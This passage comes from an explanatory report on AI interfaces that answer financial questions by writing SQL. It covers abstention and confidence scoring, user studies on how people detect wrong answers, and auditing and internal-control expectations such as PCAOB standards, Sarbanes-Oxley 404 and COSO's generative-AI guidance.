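| 9 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 99 | −2.70 | 0.10 |

The penalty λ implies a threshold for answering, just as the costs did. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)λ points on average, while abstaining on an answerable question earns none. Answering is therefore worthwhile when *p* is at least λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 90% for a penalty of 9 and 99% for a penalty of 99, which matches the cost example.

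Song and colleagues used this score to test Sentinel on 2,101 questions about hospital records. On its own, GPT-4o answered 84% of the questions, and 54% of its answers were right. With Sentinel and a penalty of 1, coverage fell to 55% and accuracy rose to 69%, which raised the score from 0.08 to 0.24. With a penalty of 9, GPT-4o alone scored −3.02. Sentinel withheld almost every answer and scored 0.03, the same as declining every question. Withholding was right for an agent that made so many mistakes, but it left users with almost no answers.

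### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. It needs a set of calibration questions for which the company already knows the right answers. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, study a simple version that works on finished answers. It generates 50 queries per question and uses the share in the largest agreeing group as the confidence score. The software then looks for the lowest threshold that would have kept the number of wrong answers within this limit:

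```
(wrong answers given + 1) / (calibration questions + 1)  ≤  target
```

With 1,000 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers. A target of 1% needs at least 99 calibration questions, even if the interface answers them all correctly.

The guarantee is that, on average, the system will answer no more than 5% of all future questions wrongly. That total includes questions the system declines to answer, so the guarantee does not limit selective risk, which is the error rate among the questions it does answer. An interface that receives 1,000 questions, answers 100 and gets 50 of those wrong meets the 5% target, even though half of its answers are wrong.

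The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means that future questions and the calibration questions must be as similar as if they had been drawn at random from the same pool. A new chart of accounts or a department that asks different kinds of questions could break that assumption.

The guarantee depends on correct labels for the calibration answers. Liu and colleagues set a target error rate of 10% and labelled answers in the usual way, by comparing results on one database. When SQL experts judged the answers of two models, the actual error rates were 20.0% and 17.2%. The experts rejected some queries that had matched the reference result by accident.

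*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method at an earlier stage, schema linking, in which a language model lists the tables and columns that a question needs. While the model writes the list, small classifiers use its hidden states, the numbers that its layers compute, to predict whether the next token will be a mistake. If they predict a mistake, the system, called RTS, abstains or asks a person whether the table or column is relevant.

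At the settings the researchers used, the combined classifiers' prediction is guaranteed to include the right verdict on a token at least 80% of the time. In practice, RTS chose exactly the right tables for 98.9% of the BIRD questions on which it did not abstain. It abstained on about 32% of all questions, and on 12.8% of all questions it abstained even though the model would have been right.

The guarantee does not cover the finished query. Even when people answered RTS's questions and the tables and columns were almost always right, two models wrote correct SQL for only about 65% of the BIRD questions. In the ledger example, a query could use the right status column and still filter for drafts. RTS also needs access to the model's hidden states, which rules out most commercial models. Chen and colleagues did not address data that change over time.

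### Errors that a confidence score can miss

If the model has no information about the intercompany column, all five of its queries may leave out the filter and agree on 1,090,000, giving the wrong answer a score of 100%. In the Spider test, at least four of the five queries agreed on about 40 of the 73 wrong answers. Richardson found that agreement was least informative on simple queries, where the model was often unanimous and wrong. A judge did better on those, but a judge that has not seen the company's definition of revenue also lacks the information needed to spot the missing intercompany filter.

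A score can also stop working when the schema changes. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, tested a filter that rejects a query if any of its tokens is too uncertain. With the older model T5-3B, they compared a hospital benchmark that kept the same database with a set of databases that the model had not seen in training:

| | Same database | New databases |
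|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 91.9% | 81.6% |
| Questions answered correctly without the filter | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Questions answered correctly with the filter | 62.6% | 26.5% |

On new databases, the filter rejected more than half of the correct queries. The hospital benchmark was also easier in one respect, because it included unanswerable questions, which the filter caught more easily than wrong SQL. Adjusting the scores improved calibration but requires labelled questions from the new database.

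Richardson got a similar result with models trained to judge queries. Their AUROC was 0.77 to 0.80 on familiar databases but only about 0.66 on new ones, where GPT-4o scored 0.71 without any training for the task. A trained judge can still be a cheap option for a company whose schema rarely changes, provided the company retests the judge after each change.

No score based on the query can show that the data are wrong. Venkat and Anjali give an illustrative example of a user who asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The query counts the rows that name the state in the location column and returns 2. The correct answer is 213. The query misses the other sites because staff stopped filling in that column years ago and now record the state in the site's code. Five queries could easily all return 2. A score also can't show that the warehouse has not yet loaded some entries,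 so the company needs a separate check for that.

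## What should the person asking see beside the figure?

Suppose the interface shows an 81% confidence score beside the sales director's revenue figure. The director can't tell from the score what to do next, because it combines three separate doubts.

| Doubt | Example | Suitable display |
|---|---|---|
| What did the question mean? | Whether "revenue" includes intercompany sales | A clarifying question, or two labelled figures |
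| Does the query compute that? | Whether the query leaves out drafts | The definition and filters in plain words |
| Are the data complete? | Whether accountants have posted all of June's entries | The date of the last load, and whether the books are closed |

If an answer has a 90% chance of being right about the meaning, 95% about the data and 95% about the query, and the errors are independent, the combined score is 81%. An answer with no doubt about the meaning or the data, but a 19% chance of a wrong filter, gets the same score. In the first case the director should probably choose a definition, and in the second an analyst should look at the query. The reviewers in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* also judge how the agent interpreted a question separately from its choice of tables, joins and filters.

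### The revenue answer, rewritten

The bare answer "Revenue was 1,090,000" could become:

```
Revenue including sales within the group: 1,090,000
Revenue from outside customers only:        940,000

Period:    Q1 of fiscal 2026 (April to June)
Counted:   posted sales, less credit notes
Left out:  40,000 of draft entries
Data:      loaded 2 July 2026, 06:00
           June books still open, so both figures may change

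[Show steps]  [Show SQL]
```

A director who wanted sales to outside customers can now choose the second figure without reading any SQL. The label beside each figure contains the most important qualification, because anyone who copies the figure into a spreadsheet will probably leave out the other lines.

Software should build these lines from the query that ran, because lines the model writes freely may contradict the query. The company also has to decide in advance what every revenue answer must disclose, such as intercompany sales, drafts and credit notes. Otherwise, an interface that listed only the filters in the faulty query would show "posted entries" and "first quarter", and the director would have to notice that a third filter was missing.

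Developers can check automatically whether answers state their assumptions. *Lexara* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating chatbots that analyse data, scores each response on how well it discloses them. One example with full marks states that the data exclude returns, cover only 2023 and use total sales instead of net sales. A high score shows that a response states its assumptions, but not that they are true or that anyone will read them.

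The layout as a whole is a judgement. Researchers have tested several of its parts, mostly outside finance.

### Do people find errors when they can read the query?

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, tested 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten used a commercial interface, built on GPT-4o, that always displayed its SQL, and ten wrote their own queries. Both groups answered the same 12 questions and received hints about which columns to use.

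| | With the interface | Writing SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 46% | 64% |
| Plausible wrong answers from queries that ran | 28% | 22% |
| Average time per question | 7.0 minutes | 10.5 minutes |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. One participant's interface timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, and without that person, the interface group got 50% right. But the second row shows that people who can read SQL often accept silent errors, including in queries they wrote themselves.

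One question was how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten people using the interface submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, even though the faulty condition was shown on the screen. The query also counted authors called Adams, so it returned 39 instead of 21.

Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy. In the four interface sessions with usable recordings, they made approving remarks on 23 questions and got 10 of them wrong.

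The sales director can't read SQL at all, so the "Show SQL" button is mainly for an analyst who reviews the answer later.

### Steps and intermediate results

An interface can also describe the query step by step in plain language and show the result of each step. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compared this with three other displays. The 26 participants, from novices to experienced SQL users, worked through an average of 22 faulty queries each.

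| Display | Queries repaired correctly | Participants who found it most useful |
|---|---|---|
| SQL only | 55% | 7 |
| Step-by-step explanation with results | 56% | 13 |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 5 |
| Chatbot that asks about the query | 53% | 1 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Most participants said the step-by-step display helped them identify errors, but half said it didn't help them fix them. The comparison may favour plain SQL, because the researchers counted a task under "SQL only" when participants ignored the extra display, and the experienced users ignored the steps about half the time.

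*SQLucid* (2024) had better results with a combined display. It links each step of the explanation to the data, shows intermediate results and lets users correct the query by editing the explanation. The same group introduced editable explanations in Tian, Zhang and colleagues' *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023). According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, the 30 participants in SQLucid's study reached 85% accuracy with the tool, compared with 67% with an earlier step-by-step tool and 56% with a chatbot. SQLucid's developers ran that study, and Ning and colleagues used harder errors, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

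In Ning and colleagues' study, every query was wrong and the task was to fix it. A sales director normally expects the answer to be right, so the first difficulty is suspecting an error.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. Its chatbot analyses visits to a shopping website, and users can hover over a figure to see how the system calculated it. In one example, it reports that 31.3% of users left between filling a cart and checking out. The steps show that this is a share of all mobile visitors from South Africa, of whom 67.3% filled a cart and 36% reached the checkout. Without the steps, a reader could easily take it as a share of the people who had filled a cart. Profit margins and growth rates can cause the same confusion about what the percentage refers to.

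Two experiments with 90 people each compared the steps with program code and with no explanation. When every figure was correct, people who saw the steps rated the figures as more accurate than people who saw no explanation did. In the second experiment, which included planted errors, people who saw the steps rated the wrong figures as less accurate than people who saw code or no explanation did.

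This is the best evidence for including a "Show steps" button. But it measures how accurate the figures seemed, so it doesn't show how many people would have identified the error or refused to use the figure.

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), an older study of professionals, also supports showing intermediate tables. The analysts often did quick sanity checks on the data, and they needed to understand how the AI had grouped and added up the rows. An intermediate table with one row per sales region or company would let a finance analyst do both.

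### Can an explanation make a wrong answer more convincing?

Showing more than the figure can help because users often have information that the model doesn't have. For example, a sales director may know that a sister company is a large customer, and would recognise the problem on reading "including sales within the group". The total alone would not show the director that those sales were included.

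However, people may take a detailed explanation as a sign of careful work. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with help from a language model. When the model was wrong, their own accuracy depended on what else they saw:

| Shown with the model's wrong answer | Participants who still answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% |
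| Explanation | 17.2% |
| Sources | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources gave them something to check. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) similarly reports that longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

An agent's record of its steps can have the same effect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants could see every action and screenshot. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result.

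The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the original display. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The groups were small, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

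These findings are a reason to keep the visible part short and specific. The person asking can check a line such as "Left out: 40,000 of draft entries" against the ledger. A paragraph saying that the system carefully identified the relevant accounts would mostly just reassure them.

Many people won't click a button to see the important facts, so those facts should appear beside the figure. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices who made charts with ChatGPT rarely checked its output, although the charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws and several participants said they didn't fully trust the tool.

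### Asking first, or giving two figures

If "revenue" has two possible meanings, the interface can ask which one the user wants. This should prevent some errors, but it can also make users less careful with the answer.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied. Each person received three replies, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

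| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more willing to accept any reply, right or wrong. They accepted 60% of the faulty replies when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock personally, then suggest one that fit that preference but would arrive in two weeks, when the user needed it within one. Similarly, a director who has just chosen "fiscal quarter" might not check whether the data cover the whole quarter.

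The researchers wrote the answers in advance, so the questions could not reduce the number of faulty ones, though they might in practice. At the acceptance rates in the table, questions would have to prevent at least a quarter of faulty answers for users to accept fewer of them overall. If questions cut the share of faulty answers from 20% to 10%, the faulty answers that users accepted would fall from 7.8% to 5.2% of all answers.

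Giving two labelled figures avoids the extra exchange and shows how much the choice of definition matters. If the totals differ by 150,000, the director has a reason to think about which definition to use. If there were no intercompany sales that quarter, the totals are equal and no question is needed. But three yes-or-no choices would produce up to eight figures, so a question is better when several things are unclear. None of these studies compared asking a clarifying question with showing two figures, so this rule is also a judgement.

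### Words, numbers and warnings

Small differences in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. An older experiment, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), measured this for a range of phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
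| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The gap of 32 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is larger than most writers would expect. A company that uses such phrases should therefore standardize them and define what each one means. If the wording is left to the model, staff may treat two equally doubtful figures very differently.

Numbers are less ambiguous than words, although *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people often find words more natural. But numbers don't necessarily improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to follow recommendations with high confidence scores, but didn't make better decisions. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so they couldn't correct it when its confidence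 was low.

A system's certainty can also affect users' confidence more than its accuracy does. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. Their ratings were about 0.25 points higher when the AI was certain than when it was uncertain, but only about 0.14 points higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict made no difference to these ratings.

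Poelitz and colleagues compared a plain description with a warning. An AI system placed puzzle pieces by following spoken or written instructions from a person who could not see the board. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each move.

| What the AI's message contained | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
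| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| Precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, plus doubt about wrong moves only | 36% | 74% |
| Description, plus doubt when the model was uncertain | 50% | 60% |

In the puzzle, the original message often just repeated the instruction, much as "Revenue in Q1 was 1,090,000" repeats the words of the question. When the message described the chosen piece exactly, people accepted fewer wrong moves and almost as many correct ones. A line such as "including sales within the group" similarly describes what a figure covers, so this result is the strongest support for showing a plain-language definition, although a puzzle is very different from a ledger.

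The third row depends on an answer key, so no real product could match it. In the last row, warnings triggered by the model's own uncertainty flagged 29 wrong moves but also 13 correct ones, and acceptance of those correct moves fell from 87% to 49%. On the moves in this study, the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying errors. A better uncertainty score could give better results. When Steyvers and colleagues adjusted explanations to match a model's internal confidence, users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

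The same warning on every answer can't help the user find the wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, all 1,000 still carry the same advice to check the totals. Staff may also stop reading a warning they see every day, though these experiments didn't follow people through months of routine use.

The rewritten answer therefore mentions a doubt only when the software has found a specific reason for it, such as the open June books. It has no general warning and no percentage. A company whose confidence score works well on its own ledger can use it to decide which answers to send to an analyst, without showing the score to the director.

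### How accountants respond to confidence scores

The closest evidence from finance is *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025), which surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The firms used software that suggests a category for each transaction and shows a confidence level for the suggestion.

Experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the confidence score was low. Junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions at face value, even when the software flagged them as uncertain, according to Murray (2025) in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*. The researchers told CFO Dive that less experienced accountants may also make too little use of good suggestions. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* quotes the researchers' broader concern that accountants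 tend to follow the AI even when it suggests differing categories for an uncertain transaction.

Experience may not have caused the difference. Senior accountants may have had different clients or more time to review, and the researchers could not assign experience at random. Choosing a category for one payment is also easier than checking a total from thousands of rows, because the accountant can look at the invoice.

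A score such as "confidence: 60%" is more useful to someone who can open the ledger and investigate. A sales director who sees it is in a weaker position than a junior accountant because the director has less accounting training and no invoice to look at.

### Labels for approved answers

Some companies may want to mark certain answers as "verified". The label needs care, because a single tick could mean several things:

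| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Approved definition | The financial controller approved this definition of revenue on the date shown |
| Matches closed accounts | The total equals the one in the closed accounts for the same period |
| Passed automatic checks | Software found no invalid column, missing filter or impossible value |

The last label is the easiest to misunderstand. In one round of testing in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, a third of the answers that had passed every automatic check were wrong. A user who saw "verified" beside those answers would reasonably have expected fewer errors. An approved definition doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because the model may apply it to the wrong quarter. The approval should expire when someone changes the tables or the chart of accounts.

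People who are least able to check an answer may rely most on such labels. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked claims about data in articles with the help of an automatic checker. The participants' verdicts matched the researchers' on 76% of claims and the checker's matched on 71%, so its advice was no better than their own judgement. Yet participants with less experience of data were more willing to leave the decision to it. The study didn't test labels on financial figures. The wording in the table is a suggestion.

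### An answer that declines

Suppose the data warehouse has not yet loaded June's entries. Instead of returning the total for April and May, the interface should decline and state what is missing:

```
No revenue figure yet for Q1 of fiscal 2026 (April to June)

Missing:       all ledger entries after 31 May
Reason:        the June load has not run
Next load:     3 July 2026, 06:00
Needed today?  Ask the group reporting team, which can
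               query the ledger directly
```

This version leaves out the total for April and May because someone in a hurry could quote it as the figure for the quarter. A user who wants the partial total can ask for it, and the interface can label it "April and May only".

To write this message, the software needs a record of which periods the warehouse has loaded. It also has to get the closing status from the accounting system, where staff mark each period as open or closed.

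Missing entries and open books need different treatment. MIT Sloan reports that firms using the AI accounting software finalised their monthly statements about two weeks after month-end, and that other firms took over a week longer. If an interface declined every question about an open month, managers would get no answers about it during those weeks, when they are most likely to ask how the month went. Showing a provisional figure with its status is more practical, as long as all the entries posted so far have reached the warehouse.

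Before adopting either message, a company can test it on its own staff. It could show one group the bare answers and another the rewritten ones, include in both sets some answers that use a wrong definition or an incomplete period, and ask which figures people would put in a report. The company should count both the wrong figures each group accepts and the correct ones it rejects, because a display that makes people doubt every figure would also reduce the number of wrong ones they accept.

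## What do auditors and internal-control rules expect?

The rules that apply to a figure depend on how people use it, even if the interface makes the same mistake in every case. A sales director might ask for first-quarter revenue before a team meeting, a finance manager for a list of large credit notes to review, and an accountant for a total to put in the published accounts.

| Use of the answer | Example | What applies in a US-listed company |
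|---|---|---|
| Informal management question | Revenue for a team meeting | The company's own policies |
| Report used to operate a control | List of credit notes that a manager reviews each quarter | Internal-control rules, under which the list has to be complete and accurate |
| Figure in the published accounts | Revenue by region in a note to the accounts | Internal-control rules, plus an audit of the figure itself |

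An answer can move from one row to another after the interface gives it. If someone in finance uses the director's 1,090,000 to judge whether the revenue account looks reasonable, an informal answer becomes part of a control. A company therefore has to decide which uses to allow and what checks each one needs, rather than approve or ban the interface as a whole.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. Its standard for auditing internal control, *AS 2201*, excludes the commentary that management publishes alongside the accounts from its definition of financial statements. A wrong revenue figure in that commentary therefore need not affect the auditor's opinion on controls. Other securities rules still apply to the commentary, including those on officers' certifications.

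### Section 404 and the audit of controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the management of a US-listed company to assess each year whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective. Larger listed companies also need an external auditor's opinion on those controls. Section 404 does not apply to private companies.

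Internal control over financial reporting is the set of procedures that gives reasonable assurance, though not certainty, that the published accounts are reliable. Examples include a monthly bank reconciliation and a manager's review of unusual credit notes. Guidance that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued in 2007 lets managers choose how to gather evidence about their controls, as long as they gather more where the risk is higher.

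Management and the auditor have to use the same recognised framework. Most US companies use the *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, last revised in 2013 by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and finance bodies. The framework has 17 principles in five components: control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring.

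Under AS 2201, auditors start from the financial statements, identify the accounts and notes that could contain a serious error, and work down to the controls that should prevent or catch it. They don't have to test every control, so they may never look at an interface that staff use only for sales meetings.

Auditors check whether a control would catch errors if staff followed it (its design) and whether competent staff did follow it (its operation). The PCAOB ranks the usual tests by the strength of the evidence they normally give. From weakest to strongest, they are asking questions, observing staff, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking questions is never enough by itself, so a controller's assurance that the interface has worked well all year would not satisfy an auditor. The auditor could instead write a separate query and compare its results with the interface's.

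### Materiality and material weakness

A misstatement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Many accountants start with a threshold of 5% of a figure such as profit, but in a 1999 bulletin, SAB 99, SEC staff warned against relying on a percentage alone. A smaller misstatement can be material if, for example, it hides a change in a trend or affects whether the company meets a loan covenant.

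In the example ledger, including drafts overstates revenue by only 4.3%, but it makes revenue appear to grow when it actually fell, which an investor might well care about. If costs are 600,000, the 40,000 in drafts is almost 12% of the correct gross profit.

AS 2201 defines a material weakness as one or more deficiencies in a company's controls that create a reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. A company can therefore have a material weakness even if its accounts contain no error. A company with even one material weakness cannot call its internal control effective, and its auditor normally has to give an adverse opinion on the controls.

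The severity of a control deficiency depends on the misstatements it could allow, whether or not any have occurred. Suppose an accountant takes regional revenue for a note to the accounts straight from the interface and nobody checks it. Even if every figure is right this year, the company may have a material weakness. The PCAOB warns auditors not to infer from the absence of misstatements that a control works.

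Another control can compensate for the deficiency if it is precise enough. Comparing each region's revenue with the closed accounts would be precise enough, but comparing only the total would not.

### When a report has to be complete and accurate

Auditors use many lists and totals that the company has prepared, and they call these "information produced by the company." The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires an auditor who uses such information to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

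The company's own controls also depend on system-generated reports. The effectiveness of a control that uses one depends partly on the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness (Center for Audit Quality, 2019).

Suppose the finance manager has to review every credit note above 5,000. The first quarter's credit notes total 60,000, and eight are above the limit. The manager asks the interface for a list of those above the limit, but the model joins the ledger to a table of sales regions, and three customers have no region on file.

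| Credit notes | Number above 5,000 | Their value | Smaller ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the ledger | 8 | 52,000 | 8,000 | 60,000 |
| In the query's result | 5 | 31,000 | 8,000 | 39,000 |

The manager checks all five credit notes on the list, finds nothing wrong and signs it. The signature makes the control look effective, but the manager never saw other credit notes totalling 21,000. Running the query without the 5,000 limit and comparing its total with the ledger account would have shown the gap, whereas a more careful review of the list would not.

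If the query used the wrong date column, the list could be complete but inaccurate. The manager might see all eight credit notes but think that some belonged to another quarter. A complete and accurate list could still lack necessary detail, for example if it gave one total per customer when the manager needed each credit note.

Auditors often have trouble with this requirement even for conventional reports. PCAOB staff linked 17% of the deficiencies they found in the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles to auditors not sufficiently testing the accuracy and completeness of such data, or the controls over it.

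A newer paragraph of AS 1105 covers electronic information that the company received from outside and passed to the auditor, such as bank data. Auditors must understand where the information came from and how the company processed it. They must also test whether the company modified it, or test the controls over its handling. The paragraph applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), so calendar-year companies first come under it in their 2026 audits. If an employee uses an interface to extract bank transactions for the auditor, a missing filter or a faulty join could unintentionally change that information.

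### What COSO asks of companies that use generative AI

COSO published guidance on applying its internal-control framework to generative AI on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, starts from the premise that a model's output is probabilistic and "can be confidently wrong". Companies should therefore treat each output as a claim that needs validation.

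Under the guidance, companies should also consider whether generative AI is the right tool, since ordinary automation is sometimes more reliable. For example, the question behind the quarterly credit-note list never changes, so the company gains little by having a model write a new query each time.

Under COSO's working definition, a company relies on AI when management depends on its output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works in practice.

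| | COSO's example | Equivalent for the credit-note list |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | AI matches journal entries to documents, and a manager approves them using only the AI's output | The manager reviews only the credit notes that the interface listed |
| No reliance | AI suggests matches, and the control's owner repeats the work on all or a sample of items | The manager also runs a tested standard report and reviews that list |

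When a company relies on AI, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. The company should document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its test sample, record how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. It can keep less evidence when it doesn't rely on the AI's output.

COSO treats chat-based tools as a separate type of use and calls them among the least formally governed. Its suggestions for them include training users, logging prompts and outputs, verifying an answer before it goes into an official record, and adding a disclaimer to unverified output.

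COSO also suggests comparing the outputs of independent models. This would catch some random mistakes, but not an error in a definition that both models use. Full reperformance by a person, which COSO lists too, is slower but can start from the ledger instead of the shared definition.

In one of COSO's case examples, an older control caught an AI mistake. An AI process recorded expected expenses based on past invoices, but it did not adjust when a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, so it left out an expense. Accountants caught the omission at month-end by comparing actual results with expectations, which worked because the comparison did not depend on the AI process. The close took longer, and the company had to make an adjustment the next month.

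KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes COSO's frameworks, which set authoritative expectations for control, from supporting papers such as COSO's guidance on generative AI. The guidance is not a rule, so a company can meet the framework's principles in other ways, although its auditor may well ask why it did.

### How an interface compares with an ordinary report

Auditors already have expectations of any system that produces financial reports. A saved report meets them more easily than an interface that writes a new query for each question.

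| Expectation | Saved report | New query for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Staff can run only the reports they need | Staff may reach any table that the interface can read |
| Change management | IT staff test and approve each change | The model may change when its vendor updates it |
| Retained evidence | The report's name, version and settings identify the query | The company has to store each query with its context |
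| Repeatable results | The same report on the same data gives the same total | The same question may lead to a different query |
| Independent review | A reviewer can approve one query for repeated use | A reviewer has to check each query |

Access is the easiest of these to fix. The interface should use the permissions of the person asking, because a shared account with broad access could let a sales director see salaries by asking about staff costs. COSO also advises companies to separate the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its outputs. In the example company, the person who edits the definition of revenue should not be the only one who checks revenue figures.

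Change management has to cover the system's instructions, the semantic layer, the example queries and the database schema as well as the model, because an edit to any of them can change the result. COSO wants companies to keep a version history of such settings, approve changes and have a plan for reversing them. Reversing a change is difficult when a vendor hosts the model and has withdrawn the previous version, so the company should also retest important questions after each update.

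For significant uses, COSO's list of records includes prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, parameters and plugins. A trace can hold all of these and the query. The auditor also needs a copy of the data as it was when the query ran.

Rerunning the stored query shows only that the database added up the selected rows correctly. To find out whether the query selected the right rows, a reviewer has to read it or calculate the figure independently.

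This review needs someone who understands both the SQL and the company's accounting. A finance manager who can't read SQL may review the credit notes competently but be unable to judge whether the list is complete. The company could have an analyst check the list for completeness and leave the manager to review the credit notes.

When a vendor runs the interface, the company may not be able to inspect the vendor's controls directly. The PCAOB lets auditors use an independent auditor's report on those controls if the report includes tests of whether they worked. The report may provide evidence about how the vendor manages access and updates. It would not normally show that a query used the company's own definition of revenue, so the company still needs its own checks.

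### Why auditors can test an unchanged control once

An accounting system might block any invoice above an approved limit. The software applies this rule the same way to every invoice, so an auditor who has found that the rule works has little reason to test it again unless someone changes it.

AS 2201 calls this benchmarking. An auditor who has tested an entirely automated control in one year may conclude in a later year that it still works, without repeating the same specific tests, if:

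- controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective, and the auditor continues to test them
- the auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline test

The auditor also has to consider the data the control depends on. An unchanged program for calculating interest can still give a wrong result if someone has altered its table of interest rates. After a time, the auditor has to set a new baseline. In the PCAOB's example, a control designed on the assumption that a file would contain only positive amounts stops being effective once credits appear. A revenue query tested before the company issued any credit notes could fail in the same way.

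Benchmarking suits a control that the auditor can match to a defined program that rarely changes. It doesn't suit an interface that writes a new query each time, because the query determines which records are included. Testing one query gives the auditor no direct evidence about the next one. Keeping the same model version would not solve this, because the model may still write a different query next time.

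A company can avoid the problem by using the model only to draft the query. For the credit-note list, an analyst could correct the draft, test it against the ledger, have a second person approve it, and save it with its filters locked. The manager would then change only the date each quarter, and the auditor could treat the query much like any other saved report.

A software-enforced semantic layer falls in between. An auditor could reasonably test just once how the software turns a metric and a period into SQL, as long as the definition doesn't change. But someone has to check the model's choice of metric and period each time. A simple way is to print both at the top of the report, where its user can see them.

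### How many tests are enough?

If a company does rely on newly written queries, it can test a random sample of answers. Suppose the true error rate is *e*. The probability of finding no errors in *n* independent tests is:

```
(1 - e)^n
```

To rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the company needs enough tests that a system with a 5% error rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time. For *e* = 0.05, that takes 59 tests, since 0.95^59 is 0.0485. Finding an error raises the number needed:

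| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The company has to choose its sampling plan in advance. If it tests 59 answers, finds one error and only then extends the sample to 93, the system gets two chances to pass, and the confidence falls from 95% to about 92.5%.

A good system can also fail, since one with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 tests without an error. A system that is wrong 15% of the time, similar to Kensho's best adjusted result on company financials, would pass about once in 15,000 attempts.

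These numbers hold only if the tested answers are a random sample of the answers people rely on. The company therefore needs a complete log of those answers, which it won't have if some staff paste ledger data into an outside chatbot. Under AS 1105, auditors who pick items for a particular reason, such as size, may not project the results to the items they didn't pick. The company would learn little about its own use by testing 59 questions that a vendor chose for a demonstration. Asking one question 59 times would show only how reliably the system answers that question.

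The sample also has to come from one version of the system. If the vendor replaces the model in June, tests from March are weak evidence about July's answers. Preparing 299 reference answers would take about 150 hours at the pace of Kensho's experts. The company can reuse the answers after an update if it keeps a copy of the test data, so later rounds would take less time.

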